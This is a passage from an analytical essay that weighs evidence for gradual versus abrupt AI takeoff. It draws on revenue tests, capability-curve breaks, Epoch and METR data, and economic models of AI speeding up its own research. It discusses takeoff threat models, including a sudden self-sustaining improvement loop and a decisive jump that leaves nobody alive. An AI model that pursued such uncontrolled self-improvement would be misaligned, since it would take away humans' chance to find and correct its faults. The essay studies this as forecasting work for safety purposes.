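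$$\frac{P(\text{revenue reaches } R \mid G)}{P(\text{revenue reaches } R \mid S)} = \frac{6}{13 - \log_{10} R}$$

At $1 billion, revenue has passed two of the six steps, and the ratio is 6/4, or 1.5. At $100 billion, it has passed four, and the ratio is 6/2, or 3. Christiano expected general AI to earn about $1 billion in 2023 and thought the technology of the time could earn $10 billion to $100 billion without further progress.

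Later in the same discussion he allowed that the upper end could be as high as $100 trillion, since a takeoff could still be fast by his definition until AI earned about that much. That makes seven steps, and the formula becomes 7/(14 − log₁₀ *R*). The table gives both versions. The row for late 2026 adds Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion to OpenAI's of $50 billion. Both figures are unaudited, and OpenAI's November figure comes from unnamed sources.

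| AI revenue per year | Ratio for the gradual model, range up to $10 trillion | Ratio, range up to $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| $10 billion | 2 | 1.75 |
| $100 billion | 3 | 2.3 |
| $131 billion (late 2026) | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 3.5 |
| $10 trillion | unlimited | 7 |

Someone who initially gave the gradual model a 50% probability would now give it 76% with the narrower range and 71% with the wider one. Someone who started at 10% would now give it 26% and 21%, respectively.

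Uncertainty about revenue has little effect on the ratio. Using the reported $70 billion for OpenAI would raise the ratio in the second column from 3.2 to 3.3. Adding Google and everybody else might double total revenue, which would raise the ratio to 3.8. Christiano also suggested counting what companies spend on AI rather than what they earn, because revenue depends on whether a transaction takes place inside one firm or between two. Anthropic's filing lists $70.7 billion of purchase commitments and lease payments due within twelve months, which is close to its run rate, so counting spending wouldn't change the ratio much either.

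The shape of the assumed forecast matters far more. Suppose a supporter of the sharp-threshold model had put half of their probability above $1 trillion and spread the other half evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10 million to $1 trillion. At $131 billion the ratio would be about 1.7. With nine tenths of their probability above $1 trillion, it would be only about 1.1. The test is also one-sided, because rising revenue without a takeoff can only count against the sharp-threshold model. Christiano defended this with an example in which Alice thinks the world will end at a particular time and Bob thinks it will end at a random moment before then. Each moment that passes makes Bob's view less likely, and only the end of the world can help him. This is fair to Bob, because he accepted that risk when he spread his forecast. In the AI case, revenue could also stop growing, which would count against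 the gradual model.

Revenue is a better test of a sharp threshold than the four-year doubling, because a takeoff can fail the test of slowness that Christiano set in 2018 and still easily pass his revenue test. In the two-part economy, if AI output grows fourfold a year, takeoff is fast by his definition, but AI output has already reached about $50 trillion, half of human output, when the one-year doubling starts. That is five times what the sharp-threshold forecast allows. AI output would have to grow more than twelvefold a year for the doubling to start with AI output below $10 trillion.

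The two measures can also support different conclusions. A rapid rise in revenue makes a fast takeoff more likely by the first measure, because AI output is growing more than threefold a year, and makes the gradual model more likely by the second, because AI is earning so much before takeoff. These conclusions are compatible, because the growth rate indicates how steep the last stretch might be, while the level of revenue indicates how much AI will already have changed the world by then.

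### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes, who expects a fast takeoff from a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, said that Christiano had no right to attribute a forecast to him. If asked for one, he would look at what the systems can do and how large the markets are. He saw no reason to think the resulting forecast would be spread evenly from $10 million to $10 trillion.

He added that Christiano's theory predicts that AI will earn more than $1 billion before takeoff, which had been obvious for decades, and that it will earn more than $100 trillion, which is controversial. Only the controversial prediction should change anyone's mind. He was surprised by how small the actual revenue was.

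The point about the obvious prediction is correct, and it changes the result a lot. Suppose Byrnes was certain from the start that language models would earn at least $60 billion a year, his figure for the translation industry, and spread his forecast evenly on a logarithmic scale from there to $10 trillion. The ratio at $131 billion is then only 1.2. Nearly all of the 3.2 in Christiano's version comes from ruling out low figures that Byrnes says he never believed in. However, Byrnes admitted that he was guessing at what people used to think and hadn't checked what they said at the time, and he claimed much less than certainty about the $60 billion.

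Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff also expects that language models won't transform the world first, so some amount of AI revenue must count as evidence against a fast takeoff. He said Byrnes might change his view only as revenue rose from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, if that is the increase Byrnes considers unlikely, but Byrnes should then explain why. Christiano said he was trying to find out what is true and would update on other people's views whether or not they had stated a forecast.

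Byrnes's partial answer was that language models might level off once they were about as important as the internet, the car or the printing press. He thought this would be an enormous effect by ordinary standards but wouldn't change how people should prepare for later AI. He put the internet's economic effect above $10 trillion, though Christiano doubted it was that high. Byrnes's position is coherent, and it puts the plateau high enough that $131 billion is almost no evidence against it.

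Christiano also wanted to count the revenue as evidence about the technology. It wasn't obvious to him beforehand that training a system to imitate people would let it handle customer support or help programmers. He thought the progress up to 2023 was practically certain if large deep-learning systems were going to transform the world, and had about a 25% chance otherwise, a likelihood ratio of about 4. He said his own probability that scaling up deep learning would soon lead to transformation had risen from 25% to 50%, which triples the odds. Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by language models should update on what the systems can do, but he didn't see what the revenue added after that.

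He seems right that the two kinds of evidence overlap. Anyone who has already updated on the abilities of language models shouldn't also multiply by the full revenue ratio. But revenue does show that customers find the systems useful enough to pay for, which impressive demonstrations can't show.

The test of Byrnes's view has therefore hardly begun. With his forecast spread from $60 billion to $10 trillion, the ratio would be 2.2 when AI revenue reached $1 trillion and 4.2 when it reached $3 trillion. The combined run rate would pass $1 trillion in a little under two years if it tripled every year, and in about three years if it doubled.

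## Breaks in capability curves

AI revenue depends on customers, prices and regulators as well as on the technology. Tests of what AI systems can do measure capability more directly, and a sharp threshold in capability should appear as a break in some curve of test results.

Two kinds of break matter here. A jump is a single system that performs far above the trend, and it can skip generations of AI altogether. A bend is a lasting change in the trend's slope that leaves people less time with each generation.

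### Jumps in past technologies

The research group AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived, as AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* explains:

$$\text{size in years} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{value the trend predicted for that date}}{\text{earlier gain per year}}$$

If a record has been rising by 2 points a year and a new system scores 10 points above the trend, the jump equals five years of earlier progress. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses logarithms. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of earlier progress and large if it equals more than 100. It calls a jump robust if it clearly departs from the past trend.

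*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that, across the 38 trends studied, ten events caused large, robust jumps, including the first atomic bombs, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

About 32% of the trends had at least one such jump. This overstates how common jumps are, because the group picked trends that people had suggested were likely to contain them. A more useful figure is the yearly rate, which was about 0.1% per trend, or 1% per decade. Still, jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend, and Grace concluded that they were more common than she used to think.

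Jumps were most common in narrow measures. Sixteen trends tracked features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, and averaged two large jumps each. The other 22 trends averaged 0.3. A jump on one specialised AI test should therefore surprise a gradualist much less than a jump in overall ability.

Two of the trends were in AI, and neither had even a moderate jump. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a result four years ahead of the trend stood out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of a short trend.

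The survey doesn't test Christiano's claim that jumps are rare in crowded fields, which Grace lists among the questions still to be answered.

She also noticed that jumps tend to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had such changes, and in fourteen of those at least one coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is also a warning of faster progress afterwards.

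### How the choice of measure matters

The size of a jump depends on the curve people expected. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the sizes of British warships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that keeps getting steeper and approaches infinity at a fixed date. The ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. People who already expect AI progress to accelerate will similarly find fewer jumps than people who extend a straight line.

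Whether a break appears depends just as much on the quantity measured. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first atomic bombs had about 4,500 times the power of TNT by weight, which put them about 5,600 years ahead of the earlier trend if that trend was exponential. But Grace found no clear jump in destructive power per dollar, although the cost estimates are very uncertain.

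In a discussion with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky said that somebody could surely draw a graph on which nuclear weapons look like business as usual. He suspected that people who like smooth graphs go looking for them.

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about breaks in capability curves using the example of Go. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. DeepMind's figures put AlphaZero about 3,200 points above a program from 2012, which meant 16 years of progress in about five and put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano had first measured progress in "stones", a unit of playing strength taken from Go handicaps, and had estimated a lead of about six years after allowing for extra computing power. Yudkowsky worried that somebody had chosen stones in hindsight to make the result look predictable.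 Christiano replied that the graph he had used dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. His final estimate was about ten years, just enough to count as a moderate jump.

Steady progress can also produce a real jump when a separate requirement has to be met first. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ocean liners. Planes kept improving, but they didn't have the range until 1919. By then they crossed about four times as fast as the quickest liner, so the record jumped. Yudkowsky made a similar point about GPT-3, comparing it to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations but is almost worthless.

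This mechanism gives some support to both the sharp-threshold and gradual models. The jump is real for anyone who depends on crossing times, but people who had followed the speed and range of planes could have predicted it. Grace says the same of the first intercontinental missiles.

### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues argued that large language models acquire some abilities suddenly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, while those with 13 billion or more clearly did better than chance.

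Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. They blamed the scoring. Suppose that an answer has ten parts, that a model gets each part right with probability *p*, and that the scorer gives credit only if all ten are right. The score is then *p*¹⁰:

| Accuracy on each part | Score for the whole answer |
|---|---|
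| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first 20 percentage points of improvement barely change the score, while going from 90% to 99% raises it by 55 points. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the sudden gains became smooth. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks just by choosing a strict scoring method.

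This reply is right that anyone who measured performance on the individual steps could have predicted the gain. But it is less reassuring about consequences. A ten-step cyberattack fails if any step fails, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters.

More recent work suggests that scoring doesn't fully explain the jumps. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small models of the same design many times from different random starting points. On some tasks the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the task well and one that had hardly learned it. As the models got larger, the share in the successful group rose smoothly, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could still see a sudden jump by chance. Developers usually train only one model at the largest scale, so they could see the same kind of jump.

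The debate has also shifted from how capability changes with model size to how it changes with release date. Developers had begun improving models through new kinds of training as well as through scale, and researchers debated whether the best system at each date still fit the trend.

### The bend of 2024

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Non-reasoning models had been gaining 6 points a year.

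An earlier Epoch AI analysis placed the bend in April 2024, with growth rising from about 8 points a year to about 15. For that analysis, Epoch AI looked for the date that best divided the series and used uncertain scores from before 2023. For the later one, it sorted models by type. Epoch AI also warns that a method that assumes a single break may miss a more continuous acceleration.

The most careful test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fitted eight curves to each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data don't determine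 the exact rate of growth.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no bend. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It has about a year of data from before reasoning models, which could easily be too little to reveal a bend. But the other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models on huge numbers of problems. The bend may be much weaker in work that is harder to check.

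OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, when the trend for older models stood at 134.3 and was rising by 6.4 points a year. That put o1 8.4 points, or about 1.3 years, ahead of the trend. This is the clearest jump on the index since GPT-4. It came with a bend, and most of the bends that Grace looked at also came with a jump. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of o1 ten weeks later, so the jump didn't leave one company alone at the front for long.

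The record then rose steadily, at 14.8 points a year from September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025 and at 14.9 from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### The Epoch index in late 2026

Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 167 when it came out on 3 September. That is a gain of 4.5 points in 86 days. At 14 points a year the expected gain was 3.3 points, and at 15 it was 3.5, so the excess is about one point:

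$$\frac{4.5 - 3.3}{14} \approx 0.09 \text{ years} \qquad\qquad \frac{4.5 - 3.5}{15} \approx 0.07 \text{ years}$$

GPT-6 Astra was therefore about a month early. The 90% interval for Fable 5's score alone ran from 159.3 to 165.8, so re-estimating the scores could easily remove the excess or double it. On this index, Astra was not the break with earlier models that some press coverage described.

A more unusual score followed in November, when Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the pre-Astra trend. The table compares the recent scores with the trend line that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models up to June.

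| Model | Date | Score | Trend | Ahead by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 2 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 167 | 165.3 | 6 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by 11 November 2026 | 174 | 168.0 | 5 months |

The fitted line puts Astra six weeks ahead instead of a month, because Fable 5 was itself slightly above the line.

If the old trend still held, the chance of a score of 174 or more was about 5%. The record has risen by 11.5 points since June, a rate of about 27 points a year. If each score is uncertain by about 3 points and the errors are independent, the true rate could be from about 16 to 38 points a year. This may be the start of a second bend, or one lucky reading before scores return to the trend.

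It doesn't look like a jump by a single system. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the index soon afterwards. Five months is also well short of o1's lead over the older trend.

### Other series

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures progress by the length of the tasks an AI can complete. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each AI's success rate and finds the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time.

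METR (2026) found that this time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 a year and the second by about 17. The estimated acceleration depends on the method, since Epoch AI had earlier found an acceleration of only 40% in METR's data, starting in October 2024. In March 2026, after publishing these doubling times, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements.

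The series is now too limited to show a jump. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has few tasks that the newest models fail. A model that could do a month's work might therefore score about the same as one that could do two days' work.

An average can also hide jumps. GPT-5's time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon could rise smoothly even if each ability appeared all at once. METR adds that its tasks are much tidier than most paid work, and that AIs do worse on messier tasks.

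The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, keeps a similar series for cyber tasks. In May 2026 it reported that the newest models were above both trends it had fitted. This is better evidence of a break than the Epoch index gives for the same months, but it covers only one field. Success at hacking is also easy to check automatically, so developers can train for it as they do for programming.

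The most dramatic rise is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. The best AI scored 0.5% at the launch in March 2026. With the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. OpenAI cites a score of 99.9%, which Astra achieved on the same day with a different harness that managed the model's memory. Changing the harness raised Astra's score by about 37 points, more than the gap of about 33 points between Astra and Opus 5, which came six weeks earlier.

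Much of this rise could come from the shape of test scores. In the model that Epoch AI uses for its mathematics index, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where θ is the AI's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. While θ is far below *b*, the score hardly moves. As θ passes *b*, the score rises quickly, even if ability is growing at a constant rate.

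Taking logarithms of the odds of success undoes this effect. If the ARC-AGI-3 scores behave like success rates, their log-odds were about −5.3 in March, −0.8 in July and 0.5 in September. That is a rise of roughly one unit a month in both periods, which is close to a straight line. So the leap from 0.5% to 62.7% needn't be a jump in ability. This doesn't prove that ability rose steadily, because there are only three points and the scale was chosen after the fact, which is what Yudkowsky complained about. AI Impacts' measure can't be applied either, because there was no trend before March to compare the leap with.

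Broader tests showed a much smaller change. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, gave GPT-6 Astra 53 points on its index in September. That was 6 more than OpenAI's previous model and the same as Claude Fable 5.1.

### What would count against the gradual model

A bend like the one in 2024 does little to distinguish the two models (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), because Christiano expects acceleration and Yudkowsky doesn't predict the shape of the curve. The bend still matters a great deal for timing. A series of bends, each steeper than the last, would do more to distinguish the models if AI's own work on AI research were causing them.

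A jump could be much stronger evidence if people choose the measure beforehand. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky grants that some step in the process will always be continuous "on some level". Gradualists therefore can't defend their model by finding a smooth curve after a jump, and their opponents can't refute it by picking whichever test rose fastest that year.

AI Impacts' categories require jumps that are too large for a field that moves this fast. An AI could pass every plausible danger point with a jump much smaller than the ten years of progress needed to count as moderate. Ten years of progress on the Epoch index would be 140 points, almost three times the distance from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2. On METR's older trend, it would be a 400,000-fold increase in the time horizon.

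Two years of progress in a single release is a more sensible bar for a break. At the present rate, that is about 28 points on the Epoch index, roughly the distance from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. A jump that large would skip about ten record-setting models whose faults people could have found and repaired. If each round of correction takes six months, they would miss four rounds.

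The jump would also have to be broad. It should appear on a second general index and in tasks that are hard to check automatically, and persist when the harness changes. Competitors should need many months to match it, because the gradual model predicts that leads in a crowded field can disappear as quickly as o1's did, in ten weeks. A narrower jump, even one equal to ten years of progress, would be weak evidence. AlphaZero made a jump of about that size in Go, where few people had been competing.

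Suppose that a broad two-year jump within four years has a 1% chance under the gradual model and a 10% chance under the sharp-threshold model. The second figure is low because, in Yudkowsky's account, the decisive jump may come with the last system built, leaving nobody alive to record it. Seeing such a jump and surviving it would favour the sharp-threshold model by 10 to 1. Four years without one would favour the gradual model by only 99 to 90, or 1.1 to 1. The record since GPT-4 favours the gradual model by about that much, since no model has come close to such a jump.

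A stricter test would need a measure that both camps trusted in advance. According to Zvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has proposed one candidate by publishing the perplexity of its base models over time, which measures how badly they predict text before any later training. Such a curve has no ceiling like METR's and doesn't depend on a harness. But much of the change in 2024 came from later training, which base-model perplexity can't reflect, so a company's models could make a large jump in ability while the curve stayed smooth.

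## The speed of AI-driven AI research

Capability curves show how fast AI is improving, but not why. If AI systems are speeding up the research behind their successors, the companies that build them should be able to see it, perhaps before the curves steepen.

In both models, AI can speed up its own development. They differ over the length of the middle stage, in which AI contributes a lot to AI research but people still do much of the work. Yudkowsky estimates that AI would go from mediocre to great at improving AI in about a month, and says it might take only an hour. Christiano expects the middle stage to take years.

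### How long the middle stage should last

Christiano argues that when AI overtakes human researchers, progress should be about as fast as it was under people. Suppose people double the efficiency of AI every year, and AI working alone would need ten years to do the same. As AI improves, that time shrinks to five years, then two, then one, at which point AI contributes as much as people do. If AI ever needed only ten seconds, it would have overtaken people long before.

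A commenter on the debate suggested a simple equation. Let *q* be the quality of AI, *h* the improvement that people add each year, and *k* the strength of AI's own contribution:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = h + kq$$

AI's share of the progress then takes (ln 9)/*k* to rise from 10% to 90%, which is 3.2 times as long as AI alone would need to double its quality. Christiano guessed that AI would double in efficiency every six months once it did most of the work, which gives a middle stage of about 19 months. For the stage to last one month, AI would have to double its quality in under ten days. Christiano considers the equation too simple because he expects growth to keep getting steeper, which would shorten the end of the stage.

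Another commenter illustrated Yudkowsky's view with a locomotive that lacks one vital part. People can push it at 1 km/h, and once somebody fits the part, it accelerates to 100 km/h without ever travelling steadily at 20. If AI research is like this, *k* is zero until the last part is in place. A critic replied that the first steam engines worked, though badly, without many later inventions, and that they pumped water long before any could move its own weight.

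Christiano also said that one sign the stage is well under way is that AI makes people and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if a narrow program laid out a better chip and researchers could then write a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said it would count only if the whole field moved twice as fast, even with all the delays that occur in practice. The next doubling of the pace might take another six months, and the one after that three. He accepted that he would be wrong if some human gatekeeper kept the first doubling from ever happening. Anthropic also uses a sustained doubling of the pace as a test.

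As an exception, he thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI for AI research, or are unable to, and then one day change their minds.

### When progress sustains itself

Davidson and several economists use a growth model that comes from the study of innovation. Let *S* be the level of AI software and *R* the research effort that goes into improving it. The yearly growth rate of software is

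$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}S^{-\beta}$$

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as people use up the easy ones.

If AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*. The growth rate is then proportional to *S* to the power λ − β. It increases as software improves if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. The table shows two cases with λ = 0.6. In both, the first doubling of *S* takes a year.

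| | *r* = 1.5 (β = 0.4) | *r* = 0.75 (β = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10 months | 14 months |
| Fifth doubling | 7 months | 21 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 42 months |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 20 years |

When *r* is 1.5, software would become infinitely good after 7.7 years, so something outside the model has to stop it before then. But the pace rises slowly at first. It takes 3.9 years to double, then 1.9 years to double again, then about one. Whenever *r* stays constant above 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Christiano's guess of six months and then three. The first doubling therefore takes half of the available time, and anyone who measures the pace will notice it.

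A month-long middle stage is still possible in this model, but it requires a very high *r*, extremely fast initial progress, or a sudden rise in the share of research that AI can do.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* without knowing λ and β separately. While software grows at a steady rate, the extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both have been tripling each year, which puts *r* at 1, the threshold.

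This is a convenient guess more than a measurement. They measure software by algorithmic efficiency, which triples if developers can reach the same ability with a third of the computing power. The estimates they list run from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If effort triples each year, *r* is as follows:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied *r* |
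|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (initial training, earlier estimate) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (whole process, highest estimate) | 2.1 |

Effort is just as uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, so it may still be modest. But if this computing power counts as part of effort, effort could be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower *r*. The published evidence therefore doesn't show which side of the threshold software research is on.

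### Computing power and other bottlenecks

The calculation so far assumes that research needs only researchers, but they also need scarce chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments.

Suppose that research effort depends on researchers *N* and computing power for experiments *E*:

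$$R = N^{a}E^{1-a}$$

If AI multiplies *N* while *E* stays fixed, doubling *N* multiplies *R* by only 2 to the power *a*, so the effective return falls from *r* to *ar*. Economists often estimate an input's exponent from its share of spending, and one estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. With *a* = 1/3, an *r* of 1.5 becomes 0.5, and self-sustaining growth would require an *r* above 3.

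The bottleneck is worse if thinking can't replace experiments, because *a* then shrinks as AI researchers become plentiful. It is milder if better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate how far researchers can substitute for computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

Some algorithms also help only in very large models. If all algorithms were like this, a sudden burst of good ideas would make little difference until someone built enough chips to use them. Algorithmic progress has been faster for large models, but this may be because developers have kept building larger models and looked for ideas that suit them. An AI that looked for ideas that suit smaller models might not have to wait for more chips.

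AI can also run out of things it is good at improving. If training a model takes two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process. A few months of very fast progress would therefore be weak evidence that AI had crossed the feedback threshold.

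In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot in an orchard that can pick only the low-hanging fruit. On this view, each new AI model brings a burst of improvements because it can reach higher than the last, but people still have to do the work it can't.

If these bottlenecks are severe, AI can speed up its own progress only by earning money to buy more chips or by helping to build them. Christiano's kind of takeoff involves this slower loop, and outsiders would see the factories and the revenue. An abrupt takeoff needs the software loop to work more or less by itself.

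### Trials of developers

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to measure how much AI helps programmers. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

The trial is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, since the developers used models that predate most of the improvement in coding agents. It is more useful now as a warning about self-reports, because the developers thought they were about one and a half times as fast as they were.

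In May 2026 METR published a survey in which technical workers estimated their own gains from AI at 1.4-fold to twofold. This suggests an improvement since 2025, but it is weaker evidence than the trial because nobody timed the same people without AI.

A different test by METR measured what AI can do on its own in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, contestants had made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and estimated that each 1% gain in speed takes people about 16 hours of work and costs about $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The models made only small contributions. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people could have achieved a gain of about 4% with $10,000.

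The contest is a hard test for AI because people had already found most of the easy gains. But the same is true of the research that a self-sustaining loop would depend on.

### What the companies report

The companies themselves report much larger changes. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 had agents write and edit entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The amount of code each engineer adds per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

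Writing eight times as much code speeds up research by much less than eight times, because coding takes only part of a researcher's time. If coding takes half of that time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the researcher gets through 1.8 times as much work. If coding takes a quarter, the figure is 1.3. These figures are close to the gains in METR's survey.

Anthropic has also tried to measure work other than coding. It compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

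OpenAI's figures show a similar rise in use. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and about $600 by late August, according to a chart reproduced by Willison (2026). Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. In September OpenAI said it had an automated research intern that could do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. But people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam also reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

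All these figures come from companies that sell the models, and most measure how much the staff use AI. They are good evidence that AI now takes part in nearly all of the work, but much weaker evidence about whether the work is progressing faster.

### The strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues combine such figures into one estimate of whether AI progress sustains itself. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. The estimate is the product of the strengths of the three links in this loop, and progress sustains itself if it is above 1.

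On the Epoch index of capability, a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency is worth about 7 points. With an *r* of 1, the loop sustains itself if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code. It wasn't clear then that AI helped engineers at all, but by April 2026 Anthropic's staff said it made them about four times as productive. Even if that is true, productivity rose by 9% for each point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. This puts the strength of the loop at 0.56.

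The answer depends heavily on what one believes about both the gain in productivity and *r*:

| Gain in productivity over 16 points | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (low end of METR's survey) | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold (high end of METR's survey) | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold (Anthropic's staff) | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most optimistic combination is above 1, and that figure is probably too high. Research also needs computing power, so a fourfold gain in what researchers get done produces less than a fourfold gain in research. If researchers' work counts for a third of the total, 0.56 falls to 0.19.

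The middle link can also be estimated from what companies spend. Older data suggest that one more index point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. For a point to raise all research effort by 15%, running AI would have to account for at least half of research spending. No company publishes that share. The median OpenAI researcher's spending on AI, $600 a day, is half the cost of an eight-hour day at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the speedrun. If researchers' pay makes up a third of the other costs, AI accounts for about a seventh of the total, and the loop's strength is 0.14 to 0.28. This happens to match the range from METR's survey, but both estimates are rough, and the median researcher's spending may leave out a lot of automated work.

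An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. If half of the fourfold gain, a doubling, came with the last four points, each of those points brought a 19% gain, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calculation a loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

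### A doubling as advance warning

The loop should produce a lasting increase in the pace of progress well before its strength reaches 1. If people and chips keep adding to research effort at the same rate as before, a loop of strength *k* eventually multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 1/(1 − *k*), the same sum as in the reactor example. A strength of 0.2 raises the pace by a quarter, 0.5 doubles it and 0.75 quadruples it.

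This warning isn't guaranteed. The pace of research takes a year or more to respond fully to a change in the loop's strength, because research builds on earlier research. If that strength went from 0.3 to above 1 within a few months, the loop would become self-sustaining before anyone had seen the pace double.

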